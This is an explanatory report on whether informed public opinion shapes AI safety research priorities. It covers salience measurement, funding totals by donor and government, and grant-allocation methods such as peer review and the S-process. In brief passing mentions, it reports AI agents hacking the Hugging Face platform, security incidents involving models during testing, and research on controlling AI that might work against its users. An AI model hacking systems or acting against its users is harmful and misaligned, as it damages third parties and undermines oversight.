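# Does informed voting change priorities on AI risk? Public opinion, expert judgement and research funding

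## What it means to vote on a research priority

A research priority is a decision to spend money and working time on one problem ahead of others. Governments, philanthropic foundations and companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) make most of these decisions for research on AI's dangers, and they do so without a public vote. Elections, ballot measures, opinion polls and public debates give other people some influence, which is occasionally direct but more often weak. It is an open question whether people who knew more about AI would want the money spent differently, and a separate question whether that would change any budget.

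For better information to change research spending, several things have to happen in turn. People have to learn something that changes their opinions, and those opinions have to show up in votes or in pressure such as protests and lobbying. An institution then has to decide differently as a result, and its decision has to move money into research. Political scientists call part of this chain policy responsiveness, the extent to which laws and budgets change because public opinion has changed.

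Each step from public concern to research funding can happen without the next. A voter can come to think AI is dangerous and still vote on the price of groceries. A legislature can respond to worried voters with a law that limits data centres but funds no research, or it can announce a research programme and then leave it out of the budget. Research can also get money without public involvement, as when a book persuades a rich donor to fund it. Research on climate change has left one of these steps in doubt. In one study, telling people how strongly scientists agree about climate change made them more likely to acknowledge the agreement, according to *Communicating Science Effectively* (2017), a review by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. It was still unclear whether acknowledging the agreement changes people's support for particular policies.

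### AI risk and AI safety research

In its broad sense, "AI risk" means the possibility of any serious harm from AI systems. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) reviewed the evidence on general-purpose AI with contributions from more than 100 experts. It sorts the risks into three areas, one of which is misuse (heise online, *AI Safety Report 2026*). Other people use the phrase much more narrowly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard University about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Someone can regard AI-assisted fraud as a grave danger and extinction as fantasy, so agreement that "AI risk" matters means little unless the question specifies the harm.

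AI safety research is meant to prevent harm from AI. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) finds versions of this definition throughout the field and divides the work into three categories: non-empirical research on harms from AI, empirical research on how current systems work, and empirical research on preventing or reducing the harm they do. The definition is broad enough to cover very different projects, so any total for "AI safety funding" depends on which projects are counted.

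Most AI research aims instead to make systems more capable. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that mainstream researchers show what a system can do, while safety researchers have to show what nobody can make it do, even by trying hard. If a system passes 99.9% of its tests, mainstream researchers have an excellent score to publish, but safety researchers need to examine the 0.1% of cases that failed. The two kinds of work also draw on the same people and computers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an essay on competition to build AI that matches the full range of human abilities, argues that fierce rivalry gives developers reason to put most of their human and AI labour into capabilities, leaving less for safety.

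### Concern and salience

Concern is how worried people say they are about an issue when asked. Salience is how high the issue ranks against other issues, such as when they decide how to vote. The two can differ widely. After the US midterm elections of November 2026, the pollster Brent Buchanan reported that AI came last among the reasons for people's votes, at 1%, although respondents also put AI companies among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

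Salience is harder to measure than it looks. The commonest method, as the political science site Good Authority explains, is to ask people to name the most important problem facing their country. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, objected that this question mixes up two things, how much an issue matters to a person and how badly things are going on it. In Wlezien's model, at its simplest, an issue's score as an "important problem" is

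b × |S − Q|

where b is the weight the person gives the issue when judging politicians (the weights across all issues add up to 1), S is the policy the person wants and Q is the policy the government has. The most important problem is whichever issue scores highest. Suppose health care has a weight of 0.30 and a gap of 1, while immigration has a weight of 0.05 and a gap of 8. Immigration scores 0.40 and health care 0.30, so this person names immigration as the top problem even though health care counts for six times as much in their judgement. When a war ends, some other issue moves to the top without anybody's values having changed.

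In US polling from 1973 to 2000, Wlezien found that people named the economy more often when economic indicators worsened, which fits this account. Asking for the most important "issue" instead of "problem" barely helps. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, found the two sets of answers strikingly similar and concluded that a good measure of importance "remains elusive". A low rank for AI in such a poll may therefore mean that people care little about it, that they think it is going tolerably well, or only that inflation is bad this year and more people name that instead.

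None of these readings establishes what people want to spend. *Preferences, Problems and Representation* (2015) compared answers to the most-important-problem question with the public's spending preferences in the United States and the United Kingdom over time, and found that the two "tap very different things".

### Spending questions and trade-offs

Asking people directly whether AI safety research should get more money is not enough, because the question names no amount and nothing they would have to give up. Barnes, Blumenau and Lauderdale, in *Measuring Attitudes towards Public Spending using a Multivariate Tax Summary Experiment*, point out that it is not irrational to want higher spending and lower taxes when a survey asks about each separately. Most people want both, other things being equal, so the fault lies with the survey. They instead showed British respondents a summary of how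 the government currently spends its taxes, next to a proposal that changed three areas of spending and sometimes the tax level, with the sums always balancing, and asked them to choose between the two. Even with these trade-offs, respondents were on average willing to pay more tax for large increases in the major categories.

Voters also need to know how much is currently spent. *Budgetary Illusions* (Goldberg and Woodworth, 2026) traced decades of surveys in which Americans typically guess that foreign aid takes 20% to 25% of the federal budget. The true share is about 1%. In surveys that ran until 2010, the typical respondent said the share should be about 10%. Someone who holds both views will answer "spend less" and name a figure about ten times what is actually spent. If voters misjudge foreign aid after generations of news coverage, they probably have no better idea of what is spent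 on AI safety research.

Marginal value is the good done by the next dollar spent on something, as distinct from the average or total good. It can differ greatly from salience. Suppose Ana's country spends $1 billion a year on research into ten issues. She ranks cancer first and AI risk last. She also has a rough idea of how much good extra money would do in each field, and she scores this in her own units.

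| | Cancer | AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's ranking | 1st of 10 | 10th of 10 |
| Present research budget | $300 million | $5 million |
| Good done by the next $5 million | 1 unit | 3 units |
| Good done by another $5 million after that | 1 unit | 0.8 units |

If Ana had to abolish either the cancer programme or the AI risk programme, she would abolish the AI risk one without hesitating, but she still wants to double its budget by moving $5 million from cancer research. The move would lose about 1 unit of good in cancer research, where the best ideas are already funded, and gain 3 units in AI risk research, where good proposals lack funding. She would stop there, because moving another $5 million would lose 1 unit and gain only 0.8. The general rule for dividing a fixed sum is to keep moving money between programmes until the last dollar spent on each does the same amount of good.

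Ana's conclusion depends on facts that few voters know. If there were no more trained people to hire in AI safety, the next $5 million might do half a unit of good, and she would leave the budget alone, even though her ranking of the ten issues had not changed. Someone can therefore rank AI risk first and consistently oppose any more funding for it.

### Four kinds of informed vote

An informed preference is what a person would choose after learning the relevant facts and arguments. Researchers can observe it by teaching people and then asking them, or estimate it statistically by comparing people who know more with people who know less. People use the term "informed vote" for at least four procedures, which differ in who takes part and what happens after the vote.

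The cheapest way to hold an informed vote is to poll an audience before and after it hears a case. At a Harvard event on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department gave counterarguments, the audience asked questions, and attendees answered the same anonymous poll at the start and the end. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the risk of self-selection bias, since people who chose to attend and answer may differ from those who did not. The poll also asked only whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, so people could agree without giving anything up.

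In a deliberative poll, a random sample of people answer a survey, study balanced material, question experts, discuss the matter in small groups and then answer the survey again. This is much better evidence of what the wider public would think, though whoever writes the briefing material has a lot of influence over which facts count as relevant. Officials are normally free to ignore the result.

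An election result is binding, but it only decides who holds office. A voter who has read widely about AI has one vote to express views on taxes, health care, the candidate's character and everything else, and the winner receives no instruction about research budgets. Local ballot measures do put a single question to voters. According to Mills, opponents of data-centre development won 40 of 41 such contests in November 2026. But where to put a data centre is a different question from what research to fund.

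Grant evaluators who jointly divide a fixed budget come closest to voting on a research priority. In one such method, the S-process, several evaluators state how the value of each additional dollar falls as a grant grows, and software allocates the money from those curves. (Ana's column of figures for AI risk is a crude version of such a curve.) The evaluators have to trade grants off against each other, and their choices direct real money. But they are a small, selected group, so their judgement is weak evidence of what an informed public would want.

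### Facts, values and trust

Much of the hope that information will change priorities rests on what scholars of science communication call the deficit model, the view that people disagree with experts because they lack facts and should come to agree once the facts are clearly explained. The National Academies describe the model as appealing and widely held, but say that it frequently fails. Their main objection is that people also weigh their values when they make decisions, and that how they interpret a message depends partly on whether they trust its source. A person can fully understand the science, take it into account and still choose something a scientist thinks unwise. The science is also seldom as settled as the model implies.

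People who know more science are not reliably more favourable towards it, as they would be if the deficit model were right. Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008) examined the connection in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, pooling 193 national surveys from 40 countries. Drawing on that analysis and others, the National Academies concluded that the relationship is weakly positive, absent or even negative once researchers account for people's backgrounds, values and media exposure. In an earlier article in *Public Understanding of Science*, however, Sturgis and Allum found that knowledge was clearly important to attitudes towards science, but that it worked in a more complicated way than the deficit model allows.

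Values matter for opinions on AI too. *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 3,524 US adults and 425 students on a computer science master's programme, carried out in spring 2021. Individualism, egalitarianism, aversion to risk and general scepticism about technology were all important in explaining people's views. Expecting to benefit from AI helped to explain support for using it, but not support for governing it. The statistical model assumes that values shape views of AI and never the reverse, which is plausible, but the survey could not test it. The answers also predate ChatGPT. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025 and found that AI itself was not a polarised issue, but that Democrats and Republicans differed in how far they trusted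 scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. Members of the two parties could therefore react differently to the same briefing from the same scientists.

The foreign aid surveys contain evidence for both the deficit model and its critics. When interviewers told people that aid takes about 1% of the budget, the share who called it too high often fell by 20 to 40 percentage points. In 2000, Republicans and Democrats reacted to the true figure in much the same way. By 2025, 62% of the Republicans who had first said "too much" still said so after hearing it, compared with 34% of the Democrats. Goldberg and Woodworth read this as a sign that political identity increasingly shapes how people respond to corrections.

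### The counterfactual problem

Opinion can move in the expected direction for reasons other than learning. Research!America, a group that campaigns for health research, has asked Americans about AI since 2020. The share who see it mainly as a risk has grown, and the group presents the change as happening while the public learned more. But ChatGPT also came out in those years, and many people started using AI at work. To attribute the change to learning, one would have to know how opinion would have moved without it. The nearest available substitute is a group of people who lived through the same years but learned little about AI. If their worry grew just as much, learning did not cause the increase. The same reasoning applies to research funding. If a foundation doubles its AI safety grants after a campaign, the campaigners can take credit only for the money the foundation would not have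 given anyway.

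## Who pays for AI safety research, and how much

Private donors supply most of the publicly recorded money for AI safety, and governments supply less. AI companies employ many safety researchers but don't reliably disclose what they spend on them. No official body totals this spending. Adding up the funders' own figures is unreliable because they define the field differently, and it counts some dollars twice because they give money to one another.

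### Philanthropy

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, a US grantmaking organisation that was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It has given away $7 billion across all its causes, mostly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. The figures for its AI grants come from its own *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations), and as of September 2026 it was on track to commit over $1 billion that year. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led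 by Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

Some of these commitments cover several years. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might work against their users, will receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in the technology, will receive $68 million over three. Spending on research in 2026 will therefore probably grow more slowly than the commitments.

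Manifund, a platform for funding AI safety projects, gives a different total for Coefficient in 2025. Its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) counts $409 million in publicly listed grants, with $324.3 million under Coefficient's AI fund and $85 million under a fund for global catastrophic risks. But the public lists are incomplete. By mid-October they showed about $287 million for 2026, less than a third of what Coefficient expected to commit, and omitted the Resolution grant. The table below gives Manifund's figures for the main funders as of November 2026.

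| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Its own forecast of commitments |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Manifund's estimate; in June the foundation was finalising grants of over $130 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | A target on a hiring page that Longview has since removed |
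| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | The most it plans to give in all its focus areas |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million | Its own plan; it had raised over $60 million by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Results of its main 2026 grant round |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million | Its own forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15 million (Manifund's estimate) | $40 million | Private communications, according to Manifund |
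| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Manifund's estimate |
| Four smaller funders | About $7 million | About $33 million | Partly extrapolated from the year so far |

The rows add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. About $650 million of the 2026 sum depends on four organisations (the OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis) reaching an estimate, a target or a ceiling. The OpenAI Foundation's money is for its "AI resilience" programme, which covers defences against biological and cyber attacks and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of AI models.

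Manifund acknowledges that some money appears in more than one row, but does not think this changes the overall picture much. Adding the income of research groups to the spending of funders would count more money twice. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes a nonprofit research group whose backers in 2025 included Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy had put $55 million into founding that institute, so the same dollar could appear in three organizations' accounts before it reached a researcher.

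Spending on AI safety has grown steeply. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes evidence-based giving, estimated the total for 2017 at about $9 million. Annual totals for Open Philanthropy alone include $43.2 million for technical safety that year, but $30 million of this was one grant to OpenAI, a company that also builds AI. In 2023 Open Philanthropy was spending only about $46 million a year on AI safety.

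### Governments

The United Kingdom has the best-funded government institute. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional one-off £120 million for the AI Security Institute in October 2026. The institute, which grew out of a government taskforce set up in 2023, already had a budget of about £50 million a year. It tests the most powerful models before companies release them and does its own research.

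In the same announcement, the Treasury listed £415 million of spending under the heading "AI Security", including £165 million for biosecurity and £130 million for two cyber-defence programmes. Most of the money outside the institute's share pays for defences against attackers and disease, often with the help of AI, rather than for research on whether AI systems are safe. Counting the whole package as AI safety funding would therefore give a figure more than three times the institute's share.

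The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is much smaller. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, which now calls it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for fiscal 2026. It told the agency to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement and up to $10 million on the centre, according to the official statement that Federal Budget IQ quotes. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts the centre's funding at about $15 million, counting part of a government loan, and estimates that even a minimal version of the centre would need $26 million a year. Before the British increase, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* put the American centre's budget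 at roughly a tenth of its UK counterpart's.

Congress may increase funding for the federal AI security centre. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Authorisation permits Congress to spend the money later but doesn't commit it to do so. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the proposal because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed.

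Only part of the US National Science Foundation's (NSF) AI funding goes to safety research. NSF announced $100 million for national AI research institutes, but these work on AI in general, including its uses in farming and finance. Its programme on safe machine learning planned to spend $20 million over 2023 and 2024, and a quarter of that came from Open Philanthropy. A newer programme, AI Forge, which NSF runs with the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, offers universities awards of about $1.5 million each for work on understanding and controlling AI systems.

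The most convenient record of other governments' funding is a 2026 dataset of 323 events in the history of AI safety from 2005 to June 2026. It includes about €9 million from the European Union's AI Office, C$50 million over five years from Canada and A$29.9 million over four years from Australia. All the government money in the dataset totals about $339 million, some of it in multi-year budgets. Coefficient's commitments for 2024 and 2025 alone total $519 million, and the dataset lacks most of them. The compiler's conclusion that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023 therefore no longer holds, though it was reasonable given the grants then on record.

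### AI companies

Company spending on in-house safety researchers is the largest gap in the funding data. A rough estimate for 2023 is about $32 million, with a plausible range of $19 million to $54 million. It multiplies the probable size of the safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the smaller company Conjecture by twice the average salary, and leaves out much of the cost of computing. The companies have grown so much since then that the figure is of little use for 2026.

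Companies' cash grants to outside researchers are small and easier to trace. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, set up a fund of just over $10 million in 2023. Manifund reports that the fund has named no new grantees in 2026 and appears to be winding down. Mercor, a company that sells AI training data, promised $5 million in September 2026.

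The large corporate pledges are mostly for computing. NVIDIA, the chip maker, pledged $250 million over five years for UK research on AI safety and security. According to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026), the pledge is for computing capacity, not grants, and NVIDIA had not settled terms with the firms that will supply it when it made the pledge. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered Britain's new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in free use of their models. Many experiments need a lot of computing, but it does not pay researchers' salaries, and the donor sets the gift's stated value.

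Investors have also put about $268 million into start-ups that sell safety or security products. They expect a profit, so this money funds work that customers will buy.

### Safety's share of AI research

There is no precise measure of how much AI research concerns safety. The event dataset comes with a count of preprints, papers posted online before formal publication, whose titles or abstracts contain phrases specific to AI safety. This count, which includes each paper only once, rose from 351 in 2021 to 890 in 2023 and 3,813 in 2025. The main AI categories of the same archive contain hundreds of thousands of papers since 2015, so safety probably accounts for a few per cent of them at most. The share is likely to be higher in 2025 than over the whole period, because the annual number of safety papers has grown more than tenfold since 2021.

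The count of AI safety papers depends on the search phrases used. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce answers that rate well, began partly as safety research. Every major AI company now uses it to make its products pleasant and useful. Papers on this and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. Counting them all as safety research makes the field look much larger than it does if they are treated as ordinary engineering.

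Safety also receives a small share of the money going into AI. In 2023, Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion in OpenAI, more than five times the total that the funders in the table above expect to give in 2026. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports a US government commitment 500 times the federal centre's 2026 appropriation. These two government figures only indicate relative emphasis, since the $5 billion is for using AI in science and may cover a different period.

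### Why the money grew

Coefficient Giving offers two main reasons for its expansion. First, many experts, including the head of its AI safety grantmaking, now expect AI capable of transforming society to arrive sooner than they once did, perhaps within a few years. The head of grantmaking was persuaded by the rapid progress of the models, the rise of AI agents that write software, the revenue of the leading companies and daily use of AI at work. Second, Coefficient expects a wave of new donors and wants organisations to be ready for them. Research groups need time to hire and plan, so Coefficient thinks money is worth more to these groups today than in two years.

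Public opinion is not among these reasons. A funder's stated reasons may not be its real ones, especially in a post that also invites applications for grants and jobs, but the programme's history is consistent with the omission. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that the organisation took up AI safety about ten years ago, when people found the interest "really weird". Widespread public concern cannot have started the programme, though it could have indirectly helped it grow later, for instance by drawing more researchers into the field who then applied for grants.

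Governments give different reasons. HM Treasury said that its funding increase would keep the UK at the forefront of understanding AI's capabilities and risks, and that the economy would benefit only if vital services could withstand new threats. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the announcement to recent security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing, which put pressure on governments to act. The public concern mentioned in the Treasury's announcement is about work. The Chancellor, John Healey, said he shared "the concerns of working people", and the measure most directly related to them is £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs. The Treasury gave other reasons for the £120 million that went to the institute that tests dangerous models.

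### Whether money follows attention

The event dataset's compiler concluded that money and research attention rarely arrive together and that one tends to follow the other by years. If money followed researchers' interest after a predictable delay, one could guess today where grants will go in 2029.

The annual totals don't clearly show whether funding increased the number of safety papers. Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety peaked at $81.7 million in 2021, and the number of papers then rose sixfold by 2024. Research takes time, so grants made in 2021 may well have paid for papers in 2023. But ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and gave researchers a reason to study language models, whoever was funding them. Estimates of Open Philanthropy's 2024 spending also differ. The dataset has about $28 million, the donor elsewhere said about $50 million, and its September 2026 post has $168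 million for a broader range of work. Funding fell by two-thirds between 2021 and 2024 according to the lowest figure and doubled according to the highest, although some of that increase comes from the broader definition.

The evidence on particular subfields is weaker than it looks. Researchers published 657 papers in 2025 on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, but the dataset attributes about $1 million in grants to it over the whole period. That is about 37 times as many papers as the field's average ratio of papers to dollars would predict. This is a mismatch in size, not evidence of a delay between funding and research. Some of the mismatch is probably due to how grants are recorded, since grants for an organisation's general work or for training researchers can pay for interpretability without being labelled as such, and the dataset excludes company salaries.

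Research on AI control has the opposite pattern, with funding from 2021 and a boom in papers later. The early money went to Redwood Research, which formalised its control agenda only by 2023. The grants may look early mainly because the compiler classified them by what Redwood later became known for. Testing models for dangerous abilities better fits the claim that funding lags research. Specialist groups were doing it by 2022 and 2023, but the dataset lists no grants under that heading before 2024, followed by about $97 million in two years, mostly from new government institutes. One example in a dataset of only 79 itemised grants does not establish a general lag, but it does show that a subfield's grant total is a poor guide to how much research people are doing in it.

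### Dependence on a few donors

Coefficient's share of the money in Manifund's table would fall from about 72% in 2025 to 54% in 2026 if the other funders meet their forecasts. The table also has fewer independent sources of money than rows, because some funders share donors. Moskovitz is providing $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is providing the rest. Both are also backing the first round of Lightcone Commons.

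Funders decide which problems count as important. Tallinn's priorities include ways to restrict AI, such as speed limits, liability laws and off-switches. Macroscopic is interested in the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them, while Astralis is interested in safety work in Asia and Europe. A researcher whose idea appeals to none of these donors can seek money from a government or a company, but may have to change the idea.

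Berger defended philanthropy to Smith by arguing that governments will not move as fast and that companies should not regulate themselves. Redwood would not exist without donors, he said, and when AI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood to help analyse the breach. Speed does seem to be an advantage. Twelve days after the first conversation about an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for it. That is the most the federal centre could receive from Congress for all of fiscal 2026.

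Berger also argues that philanthropy should support "non-majoritarian" causes, which have a strong ethical case but no majority of voters and no paying customers. AI safety in 2015 is a good example, because a public vote would probably not have approved the early grants, even if they were wise. The weakness of the argument is that the donor decides which ethical cases are strong, and no election or market forces a correction if the donor is wrong. Coefficient's faster procedure makes this problem more pressing, since a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

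Relying on few funders also makes the field fragile. The FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave AI safety projects somewhere between $19 million and $32 million in 2022. FTX went bankrupt that November, and some recipients had to return the money. A donor can also change its mind about a recipient. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation because of the recipient's public statements, according to Manifund. A researcher with only one possible funder has reason to be careful about what they say. FAR.AI gives independence as one of its reasons for wanting several funders.

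Elected politicians oversee government funding, but that does not guarantee independent research. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026) reported that the federal centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had staff reporting to the White House, which raised concerns about its independence.

More donors are coming, and many of them will find the conflict of interest harder to avoid. Smith quotes an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that planned stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Berger calculates that spending a tenth of that each year would provide roughly $40 billion for all causes. Much of it would come from people who made their fortunes at the companies whose products safety researchers examine. Some funders already take precautions. Astralis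 refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. Coefficient invests in some AI and biosecurity companies, but by default donates its shares in them to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it does not profit from the policies it funds people to study.

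## How expert funders divide the money

Funders that have set money aside for AI safety still have to choose among applicants. Government agencies mostly use peer review, in which outside scientists score proposals and a panel combines the scores. Coefficient Giving relies on the judgement of its own grantmakers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gives each of several evaluators a share of the budget and uses software to calculate the grants. The procedure matters most when experts disagree, because a project that one expert loves and the others doubt may get a large grant under one procedure and nothing under another.

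### Peer review

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, uses a typical version of peer review. A few scientists, usually three, read each application closely and score it from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). A panel then discusses roughly the better-scoring half, and every member scores those applications. NIH ranks them by average score and mostly funds those at the top. Averaging hides disagreement, because an application that gets a 1 and a 9 has the same average as one that both reviewers give a middling 5.

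Reviewers disagree a lot. Pier and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, asked 43 experienced reviewers to assess 25 real applications. Scores for the same application were no more alike than scores for different ones. But NIH had eventually funded all 25, so the reviewers were comparing proposals that were all fairly good. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) pointed out that when proposals are this similar in quality, agreement can appear to be zero even if reviewers reliably tell good proposals from bad ones.

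An older experiment avoided this problem by including rejected proposals. Cole, Cole and Simon (1981), in *Chance and consensus in peer review*, sent new reviewers 150 proposals that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) had already decided on, half of which it had funded. The new reviews would have reversed about a quarter of the decisions. Tossing a coin would have reversed half, so the reviewers did better than chance, but the outcome still depended a lot on which reviewers a proposal got.

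Discussion makes a panel's judgement look more certain than it should. In an earlier study, Pier and colleagues (2017) had four panels score the same NIH applications before and after meeting. After discussion, the members of each panel agreed more, but the panels agreed less with one another. Discussion apparently moved scores towards whichever view happened to prevail in each panel.

Peer-review scores still contain some information about quality. In *Big names or big ideas* (2015), Li and Agha followed more than 130,000 NIH grants and found that those with better scores led to more publications, citations and patents, even after accounting for the applicants' track records.

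NSF funds some AI safety research. In December 2025 it cut the minimum number of reviews for each proposal from three to two, allowed its own staff to write one of them and made panel discussions optional, according to Granted AI (2026), a company that advises grant applicants. With fewer reviewers, each decision will depend more on who they are. Losing the discussions may matter less, if they mainly bring a panel's members into agreement.

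### One grantmaker and one colleague

At Coefficient Giving, one grantmaker investigates a typical grant and one colleague approves it. If grantmakers disagree as much as scientific reviewers do, a different pair would often have made a different decision. But this process lets Coefficient decide quickly and shape the work it funds. A review panel can only score the proposals it receives, whereas Coefficient asks its strongest grantees for bigger plans, including larger computing budgets and higher salaries, and looks for founders when it thinks a new organisation is needed.

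Dividing the money takes a lot of work, and Coefficient describes staff time as the main limit on its impact. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient's AI-focused grant teams. If they commit $1 billion in 2026, they will average about $23 million each. In a hiring appeal in May 2026, Coefficient expected a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year. It warned that with one fewer grantmaker, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. It also extended the application deadline because too few people had applied.

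The shortage is puzzling, because part-time evaluators at SFF direct millions of dollars after a month or two of work. Coefficient could do the same if that is good enough, and SFF may be doing harm if it isn't. Coefficient's staff say that some groups with funding gaps are looking for money from other donors so that they don't depend on Coefficient, and that others could use more money well, but not well enough to meet its standard. One team leader also expected that new recruits to that team, at least, would probably spend most of their time working out what is missing and finding people to build it, which takes far longer than judging applications.

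These answers explain why Coefficient wants more grantmakers than SFF's method would need. But Coefficient's staff also acknowledge that some good grantees are waiting because nobody has time to investigate them, and part-time evaluators could help with that. Smaller funders have the same problem. The blog post *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that ACX Grants funded 42 of its 654 applicants and turned down some good ideas because its evaluators could not look at them in enough depth.

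### How the S-process works

SFF's method does not require agreement. The fullest account of how it works comes from Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who was one of the evaluators (SFF calls them "recommenders") in the second round of 2021. That round gave away $9.6 million and worked as follows.

1. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor, drew up a list of candidates and chose the final group partly at random, mixing newcomers with people who had done it before. The evaluators declared conflicts of interest and voted on them. Someone with a conflict could answer questions about an applicant but could not fund it.
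2. Each evaluator gave every applicant three numbers: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the curvature of the line between those two points. One "applicant", called hold, stood for keeping the money for a later round.
3. The software picked out disagreements, and the evaluators voted on which to discuss. They interviewed applicants, argued and revised their numbers until the end of the third meeting.
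4. The donors decided how much money each evaluator would control. The most trusted directed about twice as much as the least trusted.
5. The software gave the evaluators turns. At each turn it placed $1,000 with the applicant for whom that evaluator's curve showed the highest marginal value, and it went on until the money ran out.

Mowshowitz thought his arguments in the meetings made a big difference to where the money went. But evaluators are poorly placed to judge their own influence, and the final grants don't show what the curves looked like before the discussion.

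The fund's later descriptions confirm most of the procedure. *S-Process for making grant recommendations* describes four to twelve evaluators who meet several times and use an app that simulates the results, before the donors make the final decision. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) confirms that evaluators draw curves for applicants and adds that the donor draws similar curves for the evaluators to show how much he values deferring to each. Neither mentions the $1,000 turns, so the final step may have changed since 2021.

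The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) can reuse the curves because they cover amounts that nobody has given yet. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* shows other donors where more money would go by running the 2025 curves with an extra $5 million in the budget. An ordinary vote would not provide this information. In SFF's *Initiative Committee*, for example, two to five anonymous voters approve or reject grants that the committee itself has thought of, but their approval does not show whether a project should get $100,000 or $1 million.

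### Enthusiasm and agreement

Suppose two evaluators, A and B, control $100,000 each and use straight-line curves. If the first dollar is worth v and money becomes useless at a cap of c, then once an applicant has received m, the next dollar is worth

v × (1 − m/c)

A and B give three applicants the following first-dollar values.

| Applicant | Cap | A's value | B's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $200,000 | 10 | 2 |
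| Y | $100,000 | 4 | 0 |
| Z | $100,000 | 0 | 8 |

When the evaluators take turns, A puts everything into X. A thinks even the last $1,000 does more good there than the first dollar would at Y, so Y gets nothing. B starts by funding Z. After about 86 turns, B thinks the next dollar would do as much good at X as at Z, and splits the rest between them. X ends up with about $111,000 and Z with about $89,000.

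The alternative is to average the two evaluators' curves and use the averaged curves to divide the whole $200,000. On those curves, the first dollar is worth 6 at X, 4 at Z and 2 at Y. Each dollar goes where it is worth the most, until the next dollar is worth about 1.85 at all three.

| Applicant | Turn-taking | Averaged curves | Averaged curves if A multiplies every score by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
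| X | $111,000 | $138,000 | $156,000 |
| Y | $0 | $8,000 | $44,000 |
| Z | $89,000 | $54,000 | $0 |

Z has one enthusiastic supporter and does much better under turn-taking, because B can fund it without persuading A. X has some support from both evaluators and does better under averaging. (Y gets a little under averaging because A's preferences now affect how the whole $200,000 is spent.)

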